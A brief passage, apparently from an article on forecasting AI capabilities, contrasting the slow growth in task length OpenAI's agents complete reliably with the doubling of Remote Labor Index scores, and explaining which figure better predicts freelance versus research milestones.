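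The gap between tests and real work may also be growing. Naam finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses real projects, more than doubled between July and November. Both could be right, because the OpenAI figures cover research inside one company and the index covers freelance commissions. The index is therefore more useful for predicting the freelance software milestone, and the OpenAI figures are more useful for predicting the research milestones.
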